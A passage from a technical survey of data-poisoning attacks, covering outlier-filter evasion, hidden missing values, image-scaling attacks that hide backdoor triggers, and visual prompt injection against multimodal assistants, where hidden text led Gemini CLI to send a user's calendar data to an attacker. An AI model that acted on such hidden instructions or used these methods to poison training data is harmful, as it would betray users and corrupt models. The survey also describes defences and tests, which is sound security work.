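An index near zero means that the attacker can scramble the feature selection. Xiao and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they conclude that an attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily. They did not test whether an attacker could make the method choose particular columns, such as keywords that malware authors can easily avoid. Ridge regression held up best, perhaps because it spreads its weights over more columns.

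Their rescaling limited what the attacker could do. They capped every keyword count at 20 and then divided by 20, so a file with 10,000 copies of a keyword got the same value as a file with 20. They note that without a cap, an attacker could add unlimited keywords and influence training arbitrarily. They chose a cap that did not reduce accuracy on clean data. Because the cap is a constant, poisoned rows can't change it the way they could change a maximum computed from the data. Error still rose tenfold with the cap in place, and the paper reports no attack without it, so how much the cap helped is unknown.

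### Outlier filters fitted to poisoned data

In a table with many columns, an outlier filter can measure each row's distance from the centroid of its class, the average of all rows with the same label. Poisoned rows can shift the centroid, which also shifts the filter's limits.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) made an early measurement of this effect in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Their filter applied two tests. The "sphere" test removed rows that were too far from their class centroid in any direction, and the "slab" test removed rows that were too far from that centroid along the line joining the two class centroids.

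One version of the filter used the true centroids, which a real defender would not know, and the other computed the centroids from the poisoned data. The attacker added 30 poisoned rows for every 100 clean ones. With the true centroids, no tested attack raised the error above 4%, and the calculated upper limit for any attack was approximately 7%. With centroids computed from the poisoned data, the error reached 40%, compared with 1% without poison.

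The attacker achieved this by placing almost all the poison at one point, with one label. If the two classes are equal in size, the poisoned class has 30 poisoned rows for every 50 clean ones, and its centroid moves 30/80, or 37.5%, of the way towards the poison. This turns the line between the centroids, and the slab with it, so poison far outside the original limits can still pass.

This takes a lot of poisoned data. When the attacker added 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the digit task was resilient, even with centroids computed from the poisoned data. Using the true centroids does not always help, however. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the filter used the true centroids. That table had 25,000 rows and 89,527 columns, one for each word. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks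 to the many irrelevant words, which an attacker can exploit without crossing the filter's limits.

### Poison that stays within the limits

An attacker who can add only 3% poison barely moves a centroid and has to work within the filter's existing limits. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks that pass five kinds of filter. Two were the sphere and slab tests. The other three removed, respectively, rows that a first version of the model fitted badly, rows that broke the main correlations between columns, and rows far from their nearest neighbours. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class.

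The attacks combine two ideas. The first is to put the poisoned rows close together. A row surrounded by copies of itself has near neighbours, however far it is from the genuine data. The model is also more likely to fit a cluster than scattered rows, and a cluster is more likely to count as one of the main patterns, so the third and fourth filters tend to pass it too. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does not weaken the attack on common linear classifiers with two classes, as long as the filter's limits stay fixed and form a convex region (one without dents or holes). An attacker who can produce a given model with many scattered rows can also produce it with the same number of rows or fewer at just two points, one per class. Deleting exact duplicates would not stop this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

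The other idea is for the sphere and slab tests, which a cluster of poisoned rows can't evade. The attacker constrains the search for poisoned rows to the tests' limits. After each step that increases the model's error, the search moves the poisoned row back to the nearest point that the tests would accept.

On the Enron collection of spam and ordinary e-mail, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% by adding about 124 poisoned e-mails to a clean training set of 4,137, or 3%. On the IMDB reviews, they raised it from 12% to 29%.

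These attackers had the considerable advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Each poisoned "e-mail" was only a list of word counts that might not correspond to any readable text, so a person might notice it. Results also varied between datasets, and one of the attacks had no appreciable effect on the handwritten digits.

The filters made poisoning harder. Without a limit on distance, an attacker could change the model as much as they liked. Older attacks by other researchers, designed without considering defences, failed against the filters. But Koh and colleagues show that a defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who plans for it.

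### Regression and BayesClean

Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker two aims, to cause damage and to avoid detection. The attacker chooses poisoned points that maximise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R}$$

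where $\mathcal{L}$ is the trained model's error on clean data, $\mathcal{R}$ is the risk of detection and $\alpha$ sets the balance. At $\alpha = 1$ only damage counts. The risk is lowest when the poisoned points lie about one standard deviation above or below the line that clean data would produce, where there are also plenty of genuine points.

The experiments used data on loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. TRIM, one of the defences tested, fits a line, keeps the points closest to it, fits a new line to those and repeats. It needs an estimate of how many points to discard. When the attacker put most weight on stealth ($\alpha = 0.1$), most defences made the predictions worse than no defence did. Stealthy poison damaged an undefended model less than aggressive poison did, but the defences added to the damage by discarding genuine points.

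A large amount of poison can pull the fitted line so far that genuine points have bigger errors than poisoned ones. A filter that removes the points with the biggest errors then removes genuine data. In one artificial example, TRIM started to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of them. The researchers argue that an attacker could poison that much of a training set through sensors, because devices from the same supplier often share a security flaw.

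They propose a defence called BayesClean, which takes the model's uncertainty into account. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a predicted value for each row $x$ and also a variance:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma x$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty about the model's weights. BayesClean keeps rows whose recorded value lies within a set number of $\sigma_*$ of the prediction and rejects rows much further away. It flags rows in between for inspection, though in the experiments the researchers rejected these too. When poisoned and genuine points disagree, the noise estimate rises and the accepted band widens. This should spare some genuine points that a fixed quota would remove, but a wider band can also admit more poisoned points. The user does not have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

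When little of the data was poisoned, BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences. It did better than most of them once the poisoned share exceeded roughly 20% to 30%, including when the attacker tried to avoid detection. Neural networks were harder to defend than linear models. The attacker did not know which defence the victim used, so these experiments did not test BayesClean against an attack designed to beat it.

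### Hiding true values

Most tables have gaps, because people skip questions and sensors fail. The modeller can drop incomplete rows, fill each gap with the column's mean, or use a regression to predict the missing value from other columns. Filling gaps is called imputation. An attacker who can blank out cells can exploit all three methods without entering any false values.

Suppose a table lists the incomes and house prices of six households, in units of $10,000, and an attacker deletes two of the incomes.

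| Household | Income | House price | Income after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | missing |
| B | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 40 | missing |

In the full table, the best-fitting line has a slope of 4.3, so each extra $10,000 of income goes with about $43,000 more in house price. If the modeller drops households A and F, whose incomes are missing, the slope for the other four is zero. Filling the gaps with the mean of the remaining incomes, 3.5, also gives a slope of zero. Filling them by regression gives the same result, because income and price are unrelated among households B to E and the regression predicts 3.5 for both gaps. Selective gaps can also shift averages. If the attacker had deleted only F's income, the mean would have fallen from 3.5 to 3.

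Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on values that are still visible. If it depends on the hidden value itself, the data are "missing not at random", and in general nobody can work out from the remaining data how the gaps arose. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) cites a handbook for the claim that 99% of analysts assume, directly or indirectly, that their data are missing at random. The paper's attack, called adversarial missingness, exploits that assumption.

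The attacker wants to make one column look irrelevant. Analysts usually judge relevance by a p-value, the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if there were none. They conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. The attack succeeds if it pushes the chosen column's average p-value above 0.05.

Trying every combination of cells to hide would take far too long, so Koyuncu and colleagues train a small neural network to give each row a probability of losing its value. If the modeller drops incomplete rows and the table is large, training comes close to maximising

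$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{complete}\mid Z)\;J(Z;\theta)\big]$$

where $J(Z;\theta)$ measures how well a model with parameters $\theta$ fits row $Z$. Hiding values thus amounts to giving rows different weights, and rows that are likely to stay complete count for more. For imputation, the calculation also includes the values that the modeller would fill in. The network learns which weights bring the modeller's result close to the attacker's target, with a penalty for each value it hides. The target is the best model that ignores the chosen column, which keeps the loss of accuracy as small as possible. The longest training run took less than 30 minutes on a desktop processor.

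In tests on four public datasets, the attack hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the chosen column, except in two attacks on a table of California house prices, which hid about 40%. Whenever the attacker had planned for the method the modeller used, the column lost its significance. Hiding the same number of values at random never had this effect.

With mean imputation, for example, hiding 18.1% of the incomes in the California data reduced the weight on income from 0.45 to zero, with a p-value of 0.79. Random gaps left the weight at 0.35 and highly significant. The attack made the model's predictions noticeably worse, so an accuracy test might have raised suspicion. In a table of wines, the attacker concealed the link between alcohol content and quality by hiding 5.5% of the alcohol values. An accuracy test would not have helped there, because accuracy only fell from 72.4% to 72.1%.

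The attacker must have the whole table in advance and know the type of model. A driver who uploads one photograph could not do this, but an insider or a company that supplies the complete dataset could. Digital signatures on each value would not expose the attack, because every value that remains is genuine.

No defence existed for this attack, so Koyuncu and colleagues tried two data-valuation methods meant for other kinds of poisoning. These methods score each training row by how useful it is for predicting a small set of clean examples, then discard the lowest-scoring rows. On the California data, income became significant again after KNN-Shapley discarded 30% of the rows, but the model's weights were still six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true values. On the wine data, the p-value was still about 0.1 after LAVA discarded half the rows. Neither method can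 handle missing values, so the researchers applied both after imputation, when the filled-in values looked like any others.

### A search for the most damaging errors

Like blanked cells, wrong labels and missing groups of people can ruin a table. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, built a program called SAVAGE that searches for the errors that would hurt a given pipeline most. It is a stress test for people who run pipelines, and the paper does not describe an observed attack.

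SAVAGE describes errors as readable patterns, such as "this value is missing for 95% of the applicants in a certain group who were rejected", and searches for damaging patterns at two levels. The upper level chooses which columns the pattern depends on. It starts with single columns, keeps the most damaging ones, adds another column to each and repeats until the damage stops growing or the pattern reaches a maximum length. For each combination of columns, the lower level tunes details such as the range of values and the probability of an error, using earlier results to choose what to try next.

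To score a pattern, SAVAGE corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline from cleaning to training, and measures the model's performance on test data. It treats the pipeline as a black box and uses only the final score, so it can test pipelines whose cleaning steps work by yes-or-no rules. Many poisoning methods can't handle such steps because they have to calculate how a small change in the data would affect the model, which the rules make impossible.

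Zhu and colleagues conclude that errors in around 5% of the data can severely reduce performance, although most of their detailed figures are for 10% or more. They mainly measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Blanking less than 10% of one column lowered the AUC by more than 0.05 for most of the cleaning methods they tested. Wrong labels and missing groups did more harm than blanked values. On census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the AUC fell below 0.6 for every cleaning method when wrong labels or missing groups affected 15% of the rows.

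Filling gaps with the median did worse than filling them with the mean in every experiment, though analysts often prefer the median because extreme values hardly affect it. The cause is columns that contain only 0s and 1s. If slightly more than half the values are 1, hiding a few of them changes the mean only slightly but switches the median from 1 to 0, and the software then fills every gap with 0.

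SAVAGE also found weaknesses that tests designed by hand had missed. An earlier benchmark, Shades-of-Null, used handwritten error patterns to test models that predict diabetes. With errors in 30% of the rows, it reported an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on positive cases, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87. SAVAGE found a pattern that reduced the score to 0.36 by blanking values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it, and at most two pregnancies. Unlike the handwritten patterns, this one depended on the label the model was meant to predict.

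On the census data, Zhu and colleagues compared SAVAGE with two established poisoning methods, using 10% corruption and a simple linear model. SAVAGE lowered the AUC to 0.58, while the poisoning methods lowered it to 0.79 and 0.83. The best of 100 random attempts left it at 0.85. SAVAGE has an advantage because it chooses patterns by their effect on the same test data used for the final score. The figures are therefore worst-case estimates, and an attacker without access to the pipeline and test data would probably do less damage.

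### Checks for fitted steps

The most direct remedy is to compute means, limits and centroids from rows that the company trusts, then apply them unchanged to all other rows. Steinhardt and colleagues' comparison of 7% and 40% error supports this, but their better filter used the true centroids, which a trusted sample would only approximate. The film reviews were vulnerable even with the true centroids. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested a method called DUTI, which instead uses a small set of trusted data to find the most harmful training rows. It worked well on most of their datasets but poorly on Boston house prices.

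If no trusted rows exist, a developer can use knowledge of the subject to set limits. No driver can photograph a readable road sign from 5,000 metres, so the script could reject any distance over, say, 200 metres. This would have prevented the compression in the rescaling example, but it can't stop poisoned rows with plausible values.

**Comparing statistics before and after each step.** An auditor can record each column's mean, standard deviation and number of missing values, and the number of rows in each class, then see what each step changes. None of the studies above reports testing this as a defence. If the auditor had clean figures for comparison, it would probably expose an attack that moves a centroid a third of the way to the poison. It would probably miss the attacks by Koh and colleagues, which hardly move the centroids.

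To detect hidden values, an auditor has to compare the cleaned table with a copy from before the attacker had access. In the household example, the standard deviation of income was 1.7 in the original table and is 0.9 after mean imputation. An auditor who has only the damaged table sees the standard deviation fall from 1.1 to 0.9 during imputation, which is normal because mean imputation always reduces the spread.

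An auditor can also check whether the gaps follow a pattern. In the example, they fall on the cheapest and the most expensive house. But patterns are also common in data that nobody has tampered with. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables and found that, for 91% of the columns with gaps, other columns predicted very accurately where the gaps were. A pattern is a reason to ask the supplier how the gaps arose, but not evidence of tampering by itself.

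The modeller can test assumptions about the gaps by repeating the analysis with several imputation methods or different plausible values. In the household example, filling the two gaps with 1 and 6 gives a slope of 4.3, while filling them with 6 and 1 gives −4.3. The modeller should report that the result depends entirely on the two missing values.

Koyuncu and colleagues ran the same attacks against modellers who used different methods, so their results show what a comparison would have revealed, though they did not test it as a defence. The table gives the average p-values for the attacked column in the wine data and in a dataset on German borrowers. MICE is a widely used program that fills gaps by repeatedly predicting each column from the others.

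| How the modeller handles gaps | Wine, attack planned for mean imputation | Wine, attack planned for dropped rows | Credit, attack planned for mean imputation | Credit, attack planned for dropped rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the mean | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Drops rows | below 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Fills in by regression | below 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Uses MICE | below 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

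A modeller who tried a second method would have noticed the first attack on the wine data immediately, but only MICE would have exposed the second attack. In the credit data, all four methods agreed on the wrong answer. That dataset has only 1,000 rows, and the evidence for the column was much weaker, so the attacker had less to erase. Comparing methods can therefore give useful warning of an attack, but it can't rule one out. The researchers used the simplest form of MICE, with one set of filled-in values, and note that combining several sets could make the attacks less effective.

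They also suggest jointly modelling the missing values and the process that hides them. They expect this to partly resist the attack but did not test it. Such methods rely on assumptions about why values are missing, which an attacker could deliberately violate.

**Stress testing.** A developer can run SAVAGE before deployment to find out which errors the pipeline tolerates. The search took less than 20 minutes for each cleaning method on a sample of 30,000 mortgage applications, and patterns found on a 1% sample did similar damage to the full set of 3.2 million. Random errors are a poor substitute for this search. With up to half the census rows corrupted and missing values filled in with the column mean, the worst of 100 randomly chosen sets of columns left the AUC at 0.80, while SAVAGE's search brought it down to 0.39.

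## Resizing images: pictures that change when scaled down

Most table cleaning is fitted to the data, but resizing follows fixed rules, so one image can't change how the software treats the others. However, when the software shrinks a large image, it may ignore most of the pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels it uses can change only those, so that a person sees a stop sign in the original image but the model receives a speed limit sign.

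### One pixel in a hundred

Suppose a driver uploads a photograph of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels and the model's input size is 224 by 224. The script has to shrink the photograph tenfold in each dimension. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block of 10 by 10 and discards the other 99. Only 50,176 of the roughly 5 million pixels (1%) determine the result.

If the driver overwrites those pixels with a small picture of a speed-limit sign, the script outputs that picture intact. At full size, the changed pixels are isolated dots, ten pixels apart, that look like faint noise on a photograph of a stop sign.

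Bilinear and bicubic scaling, the other common methods, take a weighted average of several neighbouring pixels, but they can skip pixels too. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which bilinear scaling shrinks a row of nine pixels. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh, so the other six source pixels have no effect.

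Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced the attack and stated it as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ to a source picture $S$ that makes the shrunken result match a target picture $T$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The condition requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within $\varepsilon$ of the target. Each pixel of $S+\Delta$ must also stay in the normal range, usually 0 to 255. The problem is easy to solve because scaling only multiplies the picture by fixed weights. If $A$ is the attack picture, the output is $L A R$, where the matrix $L$ holds the weights for shrinking the height and $R$ holds those for the width. A standard solver can work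 through one column or row at a time.

The attack depends only on the scaling algorithm and the output size, not on the model. Xiao and colleagues showed that an outsider can discover both by testing a running service. They considered 100 output sizes and six scaling methods. Each test picture checked four combinations, so 150 pictures covered all 600. They also hid a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The image-recognition services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent classified every one as a sheep or goat, and Microsoft's tagged more than 60% as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Someone poisoning a model that hasn't been built yet can't test it this way, but could test the company's previous model.

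How well the target is hidden also depends on the pictures chosen. A black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots, and a source that is barely larger than the target has too few spare pixels to hide it.

### Kernel width and scaling ratio

To calculate one output pixel, the software places a small window of weights, called a kernel, over the source picture and adds up the pixels inside it according to their weights. It then moves the window and repeats. The scaling ratio $\beta$ is the source size divided by the output size, and also the distance the window moves each time. If $\beta$ is larger than the kernel's width $\sigma$, the window jumps over some pixels. Quiring and colleagues identified this as the root cause of the attack and derived a limit on the share $r$ of source pixels that affect the output:

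$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

The subscripts stand for horizontal and vertical. When an image's height and width are each reduced tenfold, a kernel one pixel wide uses at most 1% of the source pixels, a kernel two pixels wide 4%, and a kernel four pixels wide 16%. An attacker can lower the share by uploading a bigger picture, since doubling the height and width divides the share by four.

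A scaling attack deliberately causes aliasing, in which different patterns can produce the same samples because the samples are taken too far apart. Aliasing is also why a finely striped shirt can shimmer on video.

Quiring and colleagues found the kernel widths by reading the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0. Later versions may differ.

| Scaling method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
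|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | $2\beta$ |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | $4\beta$ |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | $6\beta$ |
| Area | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |

Most of the scaling kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow had a fixed width, however much the image shrank. Pillow's kernels grew wider as the scaling ratio increased, so they covered every pixel, except in nearest-neighbour scaling.

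The researchers also found that certain scaling ratios made the attack easier in OpenCV and TensorFlow. When the ratio was an odd whole number, OpenCV centred the window exactly on a pixel, where the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels all give the neighbouring pixels a weight of zero. All three methods then behaved like nearest-neighbour scaling. In TensorFlow, any whole-number ratio had this effect. An attacker could reduce the share of pixels that bilinear scaling used from 16% to 4% by uploading a picture of exactly 1,120 by 1,120 pixels to a model that takes 224 by 224.

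Quiring and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes by asking 36 participants what they saw in attack pictures made for different libraries and scaling ratios. At ratios above 5, participants missed the hidden picture in most of the attack pictures made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always spotted it in the ones made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

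### Hiding poison from someone who checks the files

Quiring and Rieck tested whether a scaling attack can hide poisoned training pictures without making the poisoning less effective. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and set aside 40,000 of them for training. Because the attack requires pictures that will be scaled down, they first enlarged the pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256. TensorFlow's bilinear scaling then shrank them back to 32 by 32.

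The backdoor trigger was a black square in the lower-left corner of some training pictures, which were relabeled as the attacker's chosen class. With 5% of the training data altered, the model assigned almost every test picture with the square to that class, and its accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed. Hiding the square with a scaling attack, so that it appeared only after shrinking, did not change the success rate. The full-size pictures had some odd noise in the corner, which a quick check would probably miss. If the trigger is a physical object, such as a sticker on a road sign, the attacker needs the scaling attack only for the training pictures.

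The clean-label attack aimed to make the model misclassify one particular picture, such as a certain dog as a cat. The researchers blended a copy of the dog, at 30% opacity, into training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The blended dog is noticeable, but a scaling attack turns it into a noise pattern that the researchers could not see even on close inspection. Over 50 pairs of classes, adding the scaling attack lowered the success rate only slightly.

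*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) later tested hidden backdoors on ordinary photographs. VGG19 was fine-tuned on 2,000 clean photographs and 350 with a hidden trigger. The attacker's chosen class was then among the model's top five answers for 76% of new photographs with the trigger, while accuracy on clean photographs fell from 95.7% to 93.5%. However, 15% is a large share of training data to poison, and counting the top five answers favors the attacker.

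Hiding the square doesn't hide the wrong label, so a reviewer in the backdoor experiments would still find a picture of a ship labelled "frog". *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that avoids this problem, using face recognition as the example. The attacker photographs several people wearing black-framed glasses and hides each photograph inside a picture of the system's administrator, labelled "administrator". Every full-size picture matches its label, but the model learns that anyone in such glasses is the administrator. This requires replacing the whole picture, which software can detect much more easily than a small square. An attacker could also add a small hidden trigger only to pictures that already belong to the chosen class, but none of these studies measured how well that works.

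Cropping or rotating a picture before shrinking it can spoil the attack, because the altered pixels no longer line up with the ones the software uses. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the exact transformation can often compensate, but random cropping before the resize is hard to plan for. Compression helps mainly against whole-picture attacks. In the 2023 tests by Quiring and colleagues, saving attack pictures as JPEG files at quality 50 cut the success of those attacks from 100% to 24%, but the success of hidden triggers only from 78% to 74%.

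Xiao and colleagues had no evidence in 2019 that anyone had poisoned a dataset this way, and Rieck said in a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig that nobody had yet reported an attack.

### Detecting altered pictures

Most detectors work in one of three ways. The oldest method shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. A normal photograph becomes blurred but stays recognisable, whereas an attack picture turns into a different image. The second method uses neighbouring pixels to repair the ones that the scaling algorithm would use, then measures how much the repair changed the picture. The third calculates the picture's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly patterns of each spacing are present. Pixel changes at regular intervals produce bright peaks in the spectrum.

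Quiring and Rieck tested two versions of the oldest detection method, both proposed by Xiao and colleagues. The first compares how many pixels have each brightness, and the second compares how far pixels of each brightness are from the centre. With thresholds that raised false alarms on 1% of clean pictures, the first caught 94.5% of the clean-label poison and the second caught 48.2%. Neither reliably caught the hidden square, which was too small to affect totals for the whole picture. When Quiring and Rieck adjusted the target's brightness distribution to match the source, detection of the clean-label poison also dropped sharply.

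*Decamouflage* takes a majority vote among three methods. One shrinks and enlarges the picture, and another counts peaks in its spectrum. The third replaces every pixel with the darkest value nearby, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Kim and colleagues set its thresholds on one collection of pictures and tested it on another, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack pictures. It missed 0.2% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. When they set the thresholds from clean pictures alone, it still missed 0.2% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 0.1% of the clean pictures. Individual checks took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary PC. But every attack replaced the whole picture, and no attacker tried to evade the detector.

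The 2023 study by Quiring and colleagues was a harder test. It used 585 attack pictures for each combination of library and algorithm, and as many clean ones. It also included small triggers and attackers who adapt to the defenses. One of *Decamouflage*'s three methods, which counts peaks anywhere in the spectrum, did no better than chance. Photographs of objects with regular patterns, such as a car's radiator grille, also have peaks. The study's new methods check only the locations where a scaling attack must produce peaks, which the defender can calculate from the output size.

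The study mostly reports accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attack pictures, so a detector that flags nothing scores 50%. The table converts the study's figures into the share of attacks caught, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Method | Whole picture replaced | Small black square added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of peaks from expected positions | 100% (0%) | 63% (1.2%) |
| Strength of spectrum at expected positions | 99.8% (0%) | 81% (1.1%) |
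| Repair and compare, whole picture | 99.7% (0.05%) | 1% (0.6%) |
| Repair and compare, patch by patch | 94% (0.9%) | 54% (0.9%) |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare | 98% (0.5%) | 0.2% (0.8%) |

Software can therefore find whole-picture attacks reliably, but the best single method misses about one small trigger in five. Combining the second and fourth methods raised detection of small triggers to 86%, with false alarms on 2% of clean pictures. Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large dataset. If 1,000 of a million photographs contained a hidden square, the second method would flag about 800 of them, along with more than 10,000 clean ones.

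Attackers who know about the detector can alter the picture further to weaken the telltale peaks or add false ones nearby. Suppressing the peaks of small triggers reduced the second method's accuracy from 87% to 33%, while the backdoor worked as well as before. In whole-picture attacks, however, suppressing the peaks reduced the pictures' brightness and contrast and made the attack succeed less often.

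The researchers expect the other methods to hold up better. Enlarging uses every pixel of the small picture, so anything that appeared after shrinking can still be compared. Repairing pixels is also hard to evade, because the attacker would have to visibly alter the neighbouring pixels. But these methods work on small triggers only when they compare patches, and an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches, which the study did not test. Detection is therefore weakest when the trigger is small and the attacker knows the detector.

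### Preventing the attack

Area scaling removes the cause by giving each pixel in a block equal weight, so no pixel is more useful to an attacker than any other. In the tenfold example, turning one pixel in a block of 100 from black to white raises the average by only 2.55 on a scale of 0 to 255. To raise the average of an evenly dark block from 50 to 200, the attacker would have to turn at least 74 of its 100 pixels white, which would be easy to see.

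Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks specifically against area scaling. One spread small changes over every pixel, and the other changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target after shrinking, but they overwrote so much of the source that the target was visible at full size every time. The second attack typically changed about half of the pixels and never fewer than 28%. Even when the attacker could pick the source picture most similar to the target, the changes were not hidden well enough.

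These tests replaced whole pictures, but the principle also applies to small triggers. Because area scaling averages pixels, a black square can appear in the scaled-down picture only if it is already a dark square at full size. This makes the poison visible but doesn't remove it, so someone still has to look at the pictures or screen them another way.

Robust scaling has drawbacks. Area scaling reads every pixel, so it is slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, and it can blur details that the model needs. Traces of an attack also remain, so the model may misclassify the shrunken picture, though not as the class the attacker intended. Kim and colleagues add that a new scaling method may not be compatible with existing systems.

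A developer who must keep using a vulnerable scaling algorithm can filter pictures before scaling them. Quiring and colleagues replaced each pixel that the algorithm would use with the median of a surrounding window, excluding other pixels the algorithm would use. This stopped every standard attack, and the model gave the same answer as for the original picture in at least 99.6% of cases. On unaltered pictures, filtering left the model's answer unchanged about 99% of the time. The computation grows with the square of the scaling ratio, but filtering still took only about a tenth as long as running VGG19 on the picture. A faster filter, which replaces each of those pixels with a random one from the window, restored the original answer in 88% to 98% of cases.

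To defeat the median filter, an attacker had to change about 40% of the pixels in each window. Changing 20% already left obvious traces.

Prevention should come first for anyone training a model, because it doesn't depend on recognising each attack, but it doesn't reveal that someone has tampered with the data. Detection can help identify who supplied the altered pictures. It also matters for dataset publishers, since other people may shrink the pictures with a vulnerable method. The 2023 study recommends using both.

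### Attacks on deployed multimodal models

Recent work has mostly moved from training data to the pictures that users give to finished models. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several Google products and on Genspark, another AI service. The uploaded pictures contained hidden text instructions that became readable only when the system shrank the pictures. In one case, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, which then sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant's connection to other services approved every action by default, without asking the user.

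The company had to work out how each product resized pictures, because libraries implement the same algorithm differently. Its free tool, Anamorpher, makes attack pictures for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. For OpenCV's bicubic scaling, it slightly alters the dark areas of a picture so that shrinking turns them red and the instruction appears in black.

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, used the model's replies to improve the attack picture over several rounds. They report success in 84.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for fixed attack pictures. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made text that was unreadable in their test at 512 by 512 pixels but became readable after further shrinking. The attack succeeded in 58.75% of attempts on average against four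 commercial models. When they tried such pictures on web-browsing agents, only about 4% of attempts changed the agent's actions.

These attacks all leave the model unchanged and have to be repeated for each victim, so their success rates don't measure how likely a multimodal model is to learn a backdoor from hidden pictures in its training data. The attacks do show that systems in use in 2025 still shrank pictures in ways attackers could exploit.

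Trail of Bits advises against looking for the safest scaling algorithm. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the picture the model receives, and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Despite the apparent conflict with the 2020 results, the company reports no attack on area scaling. It also faces a harder problem, because an attacker hiding an instruction needs only a few readable words, and the rest of the picture can look like anything.

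Averaging may also fail against pictures that don't rely on skipped pixels. *SemVink* (2025) tested vision-language models on optical illusions with hidden content. The models almost never recognised the content at full size, but recognised it more than 99% of the time when the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. Averaging would preserve this content if it consists of broad areas of light and dark.

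### Testing a resizing step

The published kernel widths are years old, so a developer should test the exact code that prepares the training data, with the library version and settings in use. The tests below expose weaknesses in software that isn't malicious, but an attacker could write transformation code that passes them.

**Measuring the weights.** Xiao and colleagues devised a method for attackers that works equally well as a self-test:

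1. Make a black square picture whose sides equal the height of a typical upload, with a white diagonal line one pixel wide.
2. Shrink only its height to the model's input size.
3. Divide the output values by 255. Each row now lists the weights that the software gave to the source rows.
4. Repeat the test for the width.

After a tenfold reduction, area scaling should give ten weights of about 0.1 in each row, while nearest-neighbour scaling gives a single weight of 1. An all-black column means that the corresponding source row had no effect, or that rounding hid its very small weights. The developer should try several upload sizes, including exact multiples of the input size, to catch the whole-number quirk.

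A developer can test a pipeline by running attack pictures through it, made with Anamorpher or with the code that Quiring and colleagues published. If the hidden picture appears, the resizing step is vulnerable. If it doesn't, the step may still be vulnerable, because the attack pictures may have been made for the wrong settings. If the developer can't see the resizing code, test pictures such as checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges can help identify the algorithm, because each method distorts them differently.

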